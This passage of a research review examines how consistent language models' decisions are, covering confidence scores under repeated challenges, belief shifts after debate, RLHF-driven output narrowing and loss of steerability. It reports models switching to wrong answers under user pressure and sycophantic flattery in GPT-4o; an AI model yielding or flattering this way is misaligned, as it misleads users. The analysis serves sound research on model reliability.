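A model might hold its ground better if the conversation recorded how confident it had been. Earlier work had found that this helped ordinary models. The score does not come from asking the model. Software takes the probabilities of the five tokens in "The correct answer: X" and computes

confidence = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅)^(1/5)

One method adds a model's confidence score to the conversation history. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models' scores clustered around 93.5% and barely predicted whether an answer was correct (correlation 0.07). They suggest that writing a long justification makes a model more confident.

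Another possible explanation is that the formula averages over five tokens, four of which are fixed words. If the model were certain of those four, a score of 93.5% would mean that it gave the chosen letter a probability of only about 71%. The reported range of 75–100% would correspond to letter probabilities from 24% to 100%. Including the fixed words in the average could therefore hide differences in confidence.

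GPT-5.1 also had almost no room to improve. It averaged 98.50% without the scores, 98.29% with them and 98.88% with random numbers in their place. Differences this small could easily arise between two runs of the same test, and GPT-5.1 had scored 98.92% without any scores in the main experiment. Li and colleagues nevertheless treat the success of random numbers as a finding.

### Debate, persuasion and reading

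A change of position is harder to judge after an argument than after bare pressure, because a good argument is a reason to change one's mind. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After debating another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of moral and safety questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade it by supplying information, GPT-5 changed its position on 72.7%. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%.

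Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position. After debate, GPT-5 changed its choice in 40.6% of cases. In longer tests of persuasion on GPT-5 and Claude, stated positions mostly shifted in the first few rounds, while actions kept shifting as the conversation continued to ten rounds. Checking only a model's stated positions could therefore miss later changes in its actions.

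Some of these changes may be due to chance. A model that picks one side 80% of the time will change its answer 32% of the time when asked the same question twice, and the main results include no control that repeats the question with nothing in between. But chance can't explain much of GPT-5's shift after reading, because its stated positions on the same political questions changed only 1.7% of the time after web research. The models' stated positions also moved toward the politics of the text they read.

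Geng and colleagues tested whether specific arguments caused the shifts by hiding up to 200 of the sentences most similar in meaning to each question. The shifts did not consistently shrink, which suggests that a text's general slant matters more than its relevant facts. Legitimate persuasion may still explain the shifts, because a sentence can bear on a question without resembling it. GPT-5's results show that a reasoning model's positions can change substantially, but the main experiments did not compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

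### Recovering from a wrong turn

Reasoning models often returned to the correct answer after giving it up. In Li and colleagues' experiment, every model's most common pattern of failure was to stay wrong for at least two rounds and then recover. Claude 4.5 gave up the correct answer in 347 conversations, but its accuracy in the last round implies that only about 94 ended on a wrong answer. These recoveries don't prove that it noticed its mistakes. The challenges continued whether the model was right or wrong, and asking "Are you sure?" after a wrong answer could prompt it to switch back.

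Current models also lose track of long conversations that someone else has written. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave recent models Chinese dialogues of 12–76 turns. Some tasks required a model to remember an early constraint or apply a later revision. Others required it not to act until agreed conditions were met, for example not to write a quarantine plan for a batch of medicine when none of them had been. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses, though Ye and colleagues chose the tasks partly for their difficulty. Because they fixed the dialogues in advance, the test measures how well a model uses a given history, not whether it can recover from its own early mistakes.

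Sound reasoning does not guarantee a stable decision. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models that switched to wrong final answers under sustained pressure from the user, even though their chains of thought stayed factually correct from the first turn to the last. A longer or more careful chain would not necessarily have prevented the switch.

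## How much does post-training narrow a model's outputs?

Most of the models in the experiments so far were tested after post-training, so their decisions already reflect its effect on the variety of their outputs. In theory, preference tuning can turn a slight preference among human judges into near-certainty in the model. In measurements on one family of open models, post-training removed almost two thirds of the variety in the meaning of the models' answers, partly because the models made fewer mistakes. The measurements also compared whole texts, which can be very similar even if they reach different decisions.

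### How a slight preference becomes near-certainty

RLHF trains a model to earn high rewards without moving far from a reference model, which is usually the same model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The limit is there because a model that pursued the reward alone could exploit flaws in the reward model. For a prompt x, training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an output, r is its reward, and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to each output. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's outputs. It is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

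To find the best possible model, write the reward as β · log exp(r/β) and combine the two terms:

−β · E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the divergence between the trained model and a distribution proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). A divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when the two are equal:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

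Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues credit this solution to Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 work on DPO, which aims at the same optimum.

With two possible outputs, training multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded one by exp(reward gap/β). Suppose the reference model chooses X over Y 60% of the time, the reward for X is 0.2 higher, and β is 0.05. Training then multiplies the odds of X by exp(4), or about 54.6, which raises them from 1.5 to about 82 and raises the probability of X from 60% to 98.8%. Two runs of the same prompt would agree about 97.6% of the time, up from 52%. If the reference model had instead chosen Y 60% of the time, the trained model would still choose X 97.3% of the time. A reworded prompt may produce a different reward gap.

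A reward gap of 0.2 represents a very mild preference. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that the share of people who prefer the higher-reward output is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), which is 55% for a gap of 0.2. After post-training, the model therefore almost always produces an output that only 55% of people would prefer to the alternative.

According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), if a share p of the judges prefers X, training multiplies the odds of X by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent 1/β is between 10 and 100. The table shows the probability of X after training when the reference model has no preference.

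| Judges who prefer X | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98.2% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 0.1, the effect is like repeatedly asking ten randomly chosen judges and keeping only the first unanimous answer.

This amplification can be useful when raters disagree by mistake, because favoring the majority's preference removes errors, as a majority vote does. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in the preference dataset they used, and much of it may be random error. But the formula treats a rater's mistake the same way as a real difference of opinion. Xiao and colleagues add that a perfect reward model wouldn't solve the problem, because the distortion comes from the training objective.

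The formula describes the best model under the objective, and real training may end far from it. But Slocum and colleagues did see the predicted repetition. When they asked a model trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, it often gave the doctor the same name. Raising the temperature to 1.4 brought back variety but also produced strings that weren't words.

A KL penalty pulls the model toward the reference model and rewards it for spreading its probability over many outputs, and β controls both effects. Slocum and colleagues' remedy is to give the spreading effect its own weight, α, which changes the exponent on the judges' odds from 1/β to 1/α. In theory, α = 1 reproduces the judges' split, leaving aside any preference in the reference model. In practice, they got the best results with α between β and 1, because text quality fell when α was high.

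### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

Some developers leave the penalty out when a program can check the answers. The objective then has no preference between two correct answers with the same reward, so any division between them is equally good. Yet the training process itself can favor one of them, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show for a simplified model that chooses directly among a few outcomes. If p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i is its reward minus the current average reward, then

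rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Suppose two correct answers earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, while wrong answers earn 0 and have a total probability of 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so a is 0.2 for both correct answers. The rate is 0.10 − 0.06, or 0.04, so the likelier correct answer becomes more probable relative to the other. If the wrong answers are treated as one outcome and the equation is followed until their probability falls to 1%, the two correct answers end up at about 78% and 21%.

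The pressure toward a single outcome depends on the model still giving some worse answers. As those disappear, both correct answers earn close to the average reward, a approaches 0, and the drift slows down. A model that soon stops making mistakes on a question, or stops training, can therefore keep more than one correct answer, even though Sinha and colleagues call collapse onto a single outcome inevitable.

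In a test on a grid with four equally rewarded areas, a model trained with a standard reinforcement learning method ended up concentrating on one. When Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by how often the model reached that outcome, it learned to visit all four.

### Measuring variety after each stage

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence of narrowing. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), that study found that RLHF made a model's summaries more alike, both for a single text and across different texts. It found no meaningful difference for instruction following. Later researchers attributed the narrowing to various stages of post-training, but they often compared models with different training data.

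Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the change stage by stage in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release both the training data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each:

- The base model had finished pretraining but had no post-training.
- Three checkpoints came from the Think line, one after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked examples written by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty followed.
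- Three came from the Instruct line, which went through the same kinds of stages with different data. Its examples contained no reasoning and came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- Six came from the RL-Zero line, in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt from each checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6. The 15 tasks covered summarization, code, math, factual questions, instruction following, stories and contested values, and most had about 500 prompts. They deleted any chain of thought and compared only the final answers.

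Like Hägele and colleagues with open answers, they turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and

diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs

Average diversity across pairs of the 16 outputs was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 at the end of the Think line and 0.11 at the end of the Instruct line. The estimated number of truly different answers among the 16 outputs fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Lowering the base model's temperature from its recommended 1.0 to 0.6 reduced its diversity by only 11%, so temperature can't explain the gap.

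| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | only stage | 93% |

The percentages are shares of the base model's diversity. The Think line lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, while the Instruct line also lost a great deal during DPO. DPO removed only about a tenth of the diversity that remained in the Think line, but more than a third of what remained in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO did little to the Think line because there was little diversity left to remove, but that can't fully explain the difference, because these fractions already account for how much was left.

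Instruct's 38% loss is the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning, because developers started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62%, rather than from the base model. Instruct's own fine-tuning therefore restored some variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the new data's wider range of sources. That is plausible, but the new data also left out the reasoning, and retraining a narrowed model on almost any different data might restore some variety. The experiment can't separate these causes.

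The effects also vary widely between tasks. On GSM8K, DPO raised the Instruct line's diversity by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. On summaries of one set of news articles, the RL-Zero models kept only 71% of the base model's diversity. How much each stage narrows outputs depends on the data, the task and how varied the model's outputs already are.

RL-Zero's 93% for variety may be high mainly because reinforcement learning changed those models so little, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is nearly harmless to variety. The RL-Zero models improved much less than Instruct and Think. They solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

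### Fewer mistakes, or fewer ways of being right?

A model that stops making mistakes will produce less varied outputs even if its correct answers are as varied as before. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity using only correct outputs on six tasks with checkable answers. For example, if diversity falls by 0.12 among all outputs and by 0.085 among correct ones, about 70% of the narrowing remains after removing the errors.

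| Task | All outputs, base → Think | Correct outputs, base → Think | Share that remains, from these figures | Share that Karouzos and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules) | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 | 95% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.051 | 0.135 → 0.050 | 70% | 57–64% for math |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.062 | 0.119 → 0.059 | 71% | 57–64% for math |
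| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.122 | 0.145 → 0.091 | 71% | 57–64% for math |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 | 65% | 38% |

On a sixth task, the programming benchmark HumanEval, they report that less than 10% of the narrowing remained among correct outputs. Their published averages imply larger shares than their text gives, especially for MBPP, so the exact shares are uncertain. The models are also compared on different problems, because a problem counts only if the model solved it at least twice, and the base model solved fewer. Still, both the text and the averages show narrowing among correct outputs on most of these tasks.

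Two correct solutions to a math problem give the same number, so they can differ only in method or wording. On these problems, what Karouzos and colleagues call genuine narrowing therefore doesn't change the model's decision. Within-context agreement on the correct answer rises only because the model makes fewer errors.

Majority voting gives a better view of the decisions because it counts final answers. On the algebra problems, an RL-Zero model trained on math and the final Think model with its chain of thought suppressed both got about 49% right on the first attempt. A 16-sample vote raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for RL-Zero but by only 7 for Think. At least one of the 16 attempts was right on 79% of the problems for RL-Zero and on 68% for Think.

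Karouzos and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the lower diversity of the Think model's correct outputs. But that diversity can't affect the vote, because different explanations of the same number all count as votes for that number. A more likely reason is that the Think model's decisions varied less across attempts at the same problem. It tended to get a problem right on most attempts or on none.

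### Similar texts with opposite positions

Embeddings are most obviously a weak measure of decisions when the question is contested. "The tax is fair because it falls on the rich" and "The tax is unfair because it falls on the rich" share almost all their words, so their embeddings may be close together. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes value-laden topics, the Think line lost 78% of the base model's diversity, one of its largest losses.

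A second measure looks for contradictions. A classifier estimates the probability that one text implies another and the probability that it contradicts it:

logical diversity = 1 − average of [P(implies) − P(contradicts)]

The score is 0 if all the outputs imply one another, 1 if implications and contradictions balance, and above 1 if the outputs contradict one another more than they support one another. On PRISM, it was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct. Think's answers had become far more similar in meaning, as measured by embeddings, but they still contradicted one another slightly more than they supported one another.

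Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the contradictions reflect a real range of opinions or mere incoherence. The score is also rough. The classifier was built for single sentences, so they compared the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on, even though the paired sentences may be unrelated. The result is a good reason not to treat diversity collapse as proof that a model always takes the same side, but it doesn't show how often the side changed. Measuring that would require labeling the side each answer takes and counting the changes.

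### Suppressing the chain of thought

A chain of thought could itself narrow a model's answers by repeating the same argument in every run. If so, removing it should restore the variety. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on the three Think checkpoints by inserting an empty reasoning section into the output, so that the model went straight to its answer.

On 12 of the 15 tasks, the final Think model's diversity changed by less than 0.06. On GSM8K it went from 0.051 to 0.052, far below the base model's 0.172. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and not in the output format, meaning that post-training changed which answers the model was likely to write, with or without a chain of thought before them.

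They also write that suppressing the chain never restored diversity, which their own figures for summarization contradict.

| Summarization task | Base model | Think, with reasoning | Think, reasoning suppressed | Win rate against reference summaries, with → without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (forum posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% → 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% → 50% |
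| XSum (news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% → 74% |

On the forum posts, suppressing the model's reasoning restored more than four fifths of the lost diversity. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the added diversity may come from failed summaries. Developers had trained the Think model to reason before every answer, so its training included no empty reasoning sections.

This result seems to conflict with Althoubi's same-weights comparison, in which Qwen3-8B gave fewer distinct answers on MATH500 with reasoning on. The studies used different models, and only Qwen3 was trained to answer without reasoning, but they differed more in what they measured. Althoubi counted final answers, while Karouzos and colleagues compared embeddings of whole responses, which change little when a single number is wrong.

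Embedding diversity can miss changes in a model's answers. On GSM8K, suppressing the chain of thought lowered the Think model's accuracy from 93% to 75% but hardly changed embedding diversity. The contradiction score rose from 0.70 to 0.87, and Karouzos and colleagues infer that the model was producing a variety of wrong answers. This fits Althoubi's result. Reasoning can reduce the number of different answers a model gives to a math problem without making the text of its responses more similar.

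### When outputs are too varied

Training can leave a model's outputs too varied as well as too uniform. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by within-context agreement, C = Σ q(a)², where q(a) is the probability of output a. They divide the model's C by the C of the people it should imitate. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and below 1 too varied. If people split 60 to 40, two of them chosen at random agree 52% of the time. If the model splits 90 to 10, two of its outputs match 82% of the time, for a ratio of about 1.6.

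Skobelev and colleagues asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as a member of a given demographic group. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 matches the real respondents and higher values mean more uniform answers. The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on real answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median came within 10% of 1 on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make a model's answers more uniform. Qwen3.5-2B started close to 1, but on one survey its ratio rose to 2.2 early in fine-tuning before it recovered.

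Matching a population's distribution of answers is a different goal from deciding consistently. If a group splits evenly on a yes/no question, a model that imitates it perfectly will give each answer half the time, so two runs will agree only half the time.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four models on programming problems, comparing the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches. All four had already been through post-training, but the two Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than those of human programmers, and the two Qwen models wrote programs that were less alike. The median ratios, where 1 matches human programmers, ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Further fine-tuning on human programs moved all four models toward 1.

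The direction of the error depends on how far the model's average probabilities are from the target. If p is the target distribution and b is the model's average error for each answer, the expected gap in C is

variance between training runs + Σ b² + 2 · Σ p · b

Only the last term can be negative. If the target split is 70 to 30 and every training run produces a model that splits 50 to 50, the variance is 0, Σ b² is 0.08 and the last term is −0.16, so C is 0.08 too low and the model's outputs are too varied. If every run overshoots to a 90 to 10 split, the variance and Σ b² are unchanged but the last term is +0.16, so C is 0.24 too high.

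Skobelev and colleagues observed both outcomes in thousands of tiny models they trained on artificial languages with known probabilities. When models started from random weights, their outputs were too varied with very little training data and mostly too uniform with more. The outputs approached the target as the data grew. By this account, supervised fine-tuning moves a model toward the variety of its training examples and has no built-in tendency to narrow its outputs. The Think line's examples had little variety because two related models had written them all.

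## Does post-training make decisions agree across contexts?

Post-training makes a model's decisions agree across two contexts if it rewards the same option in both, and makes them differ if it rewards a different option in each. The few studies that compare base models with their post-trained versions mostly found larger shifts between contexts after post-training, but their measures make models that are close to undecided look more consistent. Developers can also train for consistency directly, but this can extend a bad answer to more contexts as easily as a good one.

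### One reward, two contexts

Suppose the reference model chooses option X over option Y with probability 0.6 in context A and 0.4 in context B. Two runs, one from each context, agree with probability 0.48. If the reward gap is 0.2 and β is 0.05, as in the earlier reward calculation, training multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded option by exp(4), or about 54.6.

| Better-rewarded option | Probability of X in A | Probability of X in B | Within-context agreement (average) | Cross-context agreement |
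|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| X in both contexts | 0.988 | 0.973 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| X in A, neither in B | 0.988 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| X in A, Y in B | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Agreement within each context rises by almost the same amount whether the reward favors X in both contexts or X in context A and Y in context B, so narrower outputs don't show whether decisions agree across contexts.

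The formula also shows where the agreement comes from. Let g_A and g_B be the reward gaps in favor of X in the two contexts. Then

difference in log-odds after training = difference before training + (g_A − g_B)/β

If the reward gaps are equal, the last term is 0, and the difference in log-odds between the contexts stays at 0.81, so the model is as sensitive to the context as before. Its decisions agree because training has moved the log-odds in both contexts so far toward X that a difference of 0.81 rarely changes the choice. A context that favors Y much more strongly could still reverse the choice.

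A small β magnifies any difference between the two reward gaps. If the gaps differ by 0.05, the difference in log-odds changes by 1 when β is 0.05, which is more than the original 0.81, and by 5 when β is 0.01. So if a reward model scores the same answer slightly differently after a rewording, training can turn that small error into a large difference in decisions.

A user's stated opinion can reverse which answer earns more reward, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. If raters reward agreement, the answer the user expects earns more, whether it is "yes" or "no", as the last row of the table shows. Pres and colleagues describe sycophancy as a side effect of training on human preferences, and note that OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o after users became frustrated with how much it flattered them.

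### Base models and their tuned versions

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) gave the same sets of related questions to base and post-trained versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi. They used GPT-4 to write the questions, on topics such as euthanasia and women's rights, then compared each model's answers across paraphrases of one question and across different questions on one topic.

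The inconsistency score measures how far a model's answer probabilities for related prompts are from a common center. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical, and about 0.46 if a model choosing between two options is certain of one on the first prompt and certain of the other on the second. On US topics, the average score across related questions was 0.12 for the Llama 3 base model and 0.19 for the fine-tuned version. The base model's scores ranged only from 0.07 to 0.20, while the fine-tuned model's ranged from 0 to 0.45. Fine-tuning made Llama 3 almost perfectly consistent on women's rights and very inconsistent on euthanasia. The human participants averaged 0.29, with a range similar to the fine-tuned model's.

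Different questions on one topic can deserve different answers. For example, a person might consider euthanasia morally wrong and still want it to be legal. Paraphrases are a better test of consistency because they should get the same answer. Across paraphrases, the fine-tuned models were generally less consistent than their base models, but the fine-tuned Llama 3 was more consistent.

A more serious problem is that the score compares probabilities rather than decisions. A model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability on every question scores a perfect 0, although two of its runs agree only half the time. A model that is always certain and gives the same answer to both paraphrases in 90% of pairs scores worse, with an average of 0.046. A base model can therefore look more consistent than its tuned version because its probabilities are closer to even.

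Some base models are that undecided. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked models to sort sentences from medical abstracts into four types of causal claim. They tested Pythia, a family of base models, and Dolly, which is Pythia after instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and sample answers). They measured the entropy of each model's probabilities over the four options, which is at most 1.39, when all four are equally likely.

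| Model | Average entropy | Accuracy on original sentences | Accuracy on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B (base) | 1.32 | 24.9% | 25.2% |
| Dolly 7B (tuned) | 0.91 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Pythia 12B (base) | 1.32 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Dolly 12B (tuned) | 0.53 | 20.2% | 21.5% |

An entropy of 1.32 fits a model that gives one option a probability of about 42% and divides the rest equally, so two sampled answers would match about 29% of the time. An entropy of 0.53 fits a model that gives one option about 87%, so they would match about 76% of the time. Instruction tuning made the 12-billion-parameter model favor one option far more strongly without making it any better at the task, since guessing would score 25%. As in the tests of option order, similar accuracy on the originals and paraphrases doesn't mean the model gave the same answers to both.

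### Are the biases inherited or added?

Researchers have also compared base and tuned models on cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. Many of these biases make decisions change between contexts. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak et al., 2023) reported that instruction tuning and RLHF introduced or strengthened three biases: the decoy effect (a change of preference between two options when a third, inferior one is added), the certainty effect (an excessive preference for a guaranteed outcome), and belief bias (the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable).

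In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) later tested where such biases come from. They compared each model's responses to a neutral prompt and to one with a biasing feature, and scored the shift from −1 to 1, with positive scores for shifts in the expected human direction. The base models scored close to 0, while the original fine-tuned versions had much larger scores.

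| Bias | OLMo-7B, base → tuned | T5-11B, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 → −0.32 | −0.03 → 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.03 → 0.39 |

The two models had different pretraining and different instruction data, so either difference could explain why their scores moved in opposite directions on two biases. To separate these causes, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on its own instruction data and on the other model's. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 biases.

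Most OLMo models had negative bias scores for the certainty effect and for belief bias on valid arguments, while most T5 models had positive scores, whichever instruction data they were trained on. Across all 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled one another more than models with the same instruction data did. On a clustering score that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlap a great deal. Grouping by pretraining also scored higher for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

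Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining and that tuning brings them out. If so, changing the instruction data would not be enough to remove a context's influence. But their base models shifted very little between contexts, so tuning still made the influence visible in decisions. Chance also mattered, since some biases were near zero with one random seed and much stronger with another.

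Agreement across contexts can rise even when the shift between them grows. Suppose a base model chooses X half the time in both contexts. The shift is 0, and one run from each context will agree half the time. If tuning raises the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.75, the shift grows to 0.20, but agreement rises to about 0.73. The larger shifts in these studies may therefore have come with higher agreement. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to count how often each version makes the same decision in both contexts. The models are also old, and the controlled experiment covered only supervised fine-tuning.

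### How often decisions still flip after post-training

Small models are far from consistent after post-training, whatever its net effect. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three instruction-tuned models choices from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They then rewrote each prompt to emphasize different values, contrast short-term and long-term consequences, or make one option more vivid, while trying to keep the facts the same. They had the models answer each prompt several times and counted how often the rewrite changed the majority answer.

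The table shows these flip rates, with the rate for ordinary paraphrases of the same text in parentheses.

| Type of reframing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on values | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Time horizon | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

The overall flip rate of 28.6% overstates the effect of framing, because ordinary paraphrases flipped about 18% of decisions. Some of those flips came from near ties, where a small change in probability can change the majority. The effect of the values rewrite is clearer among flips in which an option's probability moved by at least 15 percentage points. The rewrite caused such flips in 30–36% of cases, compared with 4–18% for paraphrases.

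Hwang and colleagues first found which option a model preferred, then wrote the values version to favor the other one, so the rewrites weren't neutral. Some rewrites may also have changed the facts. In one, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a moderator could reasonably remove the first and keep the second.

This objection applies less to changes in the order of the options. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three post-trained models compare pairs of items at temperature 0. The choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B. Huang and colleagues tested no base models, and Hwang and colleagues tested none in their main comparison, so these results show how much inconsistency remains after post-training but not whether post-training caused it.

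### A default that no longer gives way

A model can also be too consistent if it keeps its decision after receiving a good reason to change it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favor one side of a disagreement about values, then tested whether the models could still take the other side on request.

The questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, each expressing one pole of a cultural value. For example, one action might put the individual first and the other the group. Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model toward each pole of six values, for 12 runs per model. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO to GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF to Llama 3.1. Training included no questions about work or family, so the researchers could use those questions to test the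 models on new topics.

At checkpoints throughout training, they gave each model three kinds of prompt. In the neutral prompt, they only asked for a choice, which revealed the model's default. In the steering prompt, they described one pole and told the model to decide by it. In the recognition prompt, they asked which of the two actions expressed that pole. They showed the actions in both orders and averaged the probabilities, so the results can't show whether training made the models less sensitive to order.

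With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained pole on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data, even when the base model had leaned the other way. The effect extended to questions about work and family. Dierking and colleagues call this *default collapse*. It also makes decisions on neutral prompts more consistent, because the model applies the same value across topics.

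But the models also became harder to steer. At first they could follow instructions toward either pole. As training continued, they increasingly chose the trained action whichever pole the prompt asked for, and by the end the copies of Llama 3.1 could follow both instructions on almost no questions. In RLHF and DPO, models lost more of this ability when the KL penalty was weaker. The ability lasted longer when the models answered in their own words, and some could still argue for a pole whose action they no longer chose. With further training, it declined in these answers too.

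Dierking and colleagues then asked whether the models were ignoring the instruction or could no longer tell which action matched it. When steering failed, recognition usually failed too. When they fine-tuned the final Llama 3.1 models on recognition questions alone, recognition and steering both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept their trained default. The two kinds of prompt were worded similarly, so some of the recovery may be simple transfer from one to the other. Still, the experiment shows that a model can have a strong default and also respond to instructions.

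Dierking and colleagues argue that the default should serve only as a starting point that can change with context. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat to a user it knows nothing about, but it should change the suggestion once it learns that the user is vegan. The default should still hold when the new information is irrelevant to the decision.

A test containing only prompts that should receive the same answer would not detect the loss of steerability, because a model that has collapsed to one default answer would get a perfect score.

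The experiment exaggerates what happens in practice because each model received one-sided training on a single value, while developers of commercial models combine many objectives. Dierking and colleagues don't claim to describe commercial models. Their result shows that one-sided training can reduce steerability, but it doesn't measure how much steerability current assistants have lost.

### Choosing how often each view appears

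To prevent default collapse, Dierking and colleagues propose telling the training process how often each perspective should appear. They add a second penalty to the RLHF objective, which grows as the model's mix of perspectives moves away from a chosen target. If β is the weight of the usual KL penalty and λ the weight of the new one, the best mix is proportional to

(share after ordinary RLHF)^(β/(β + λ)) · (target share)^(λ/(β + λ))

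Suppose ordinary RLHF would make the model take side X 98.8% of the time, and the target is an even split. With λ equal to β, the share of X falls to 90%, and with λ equal to 9β, it falls to about 61%. The penalty changes only how often the model takes each side, so the relative probabilities of answers within a side are the same as under ordinary RLHF.

The practical version pools the answers to all prompts that raise the same value and compares the pooled mix with the target. Dierking and colleagues prefer this because a target for each prompt would require the model to vary its answer when someone repeats a request. But an even split in the pooled answers could mean that the model takes each side half the time on every prompt, or always takes one side on half the prompts and the other side on the rest. In the second case, within-context agreement is perfect, but a difference in wording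 could determine which side the model takes. Developers would need to check separately that the model takes the same side on paraphrases of a prompt.

The only test so far is preliminary and used one base model in two settings. The method moved the mix on one value closer to its target, while training pushed another value toward one extreme.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

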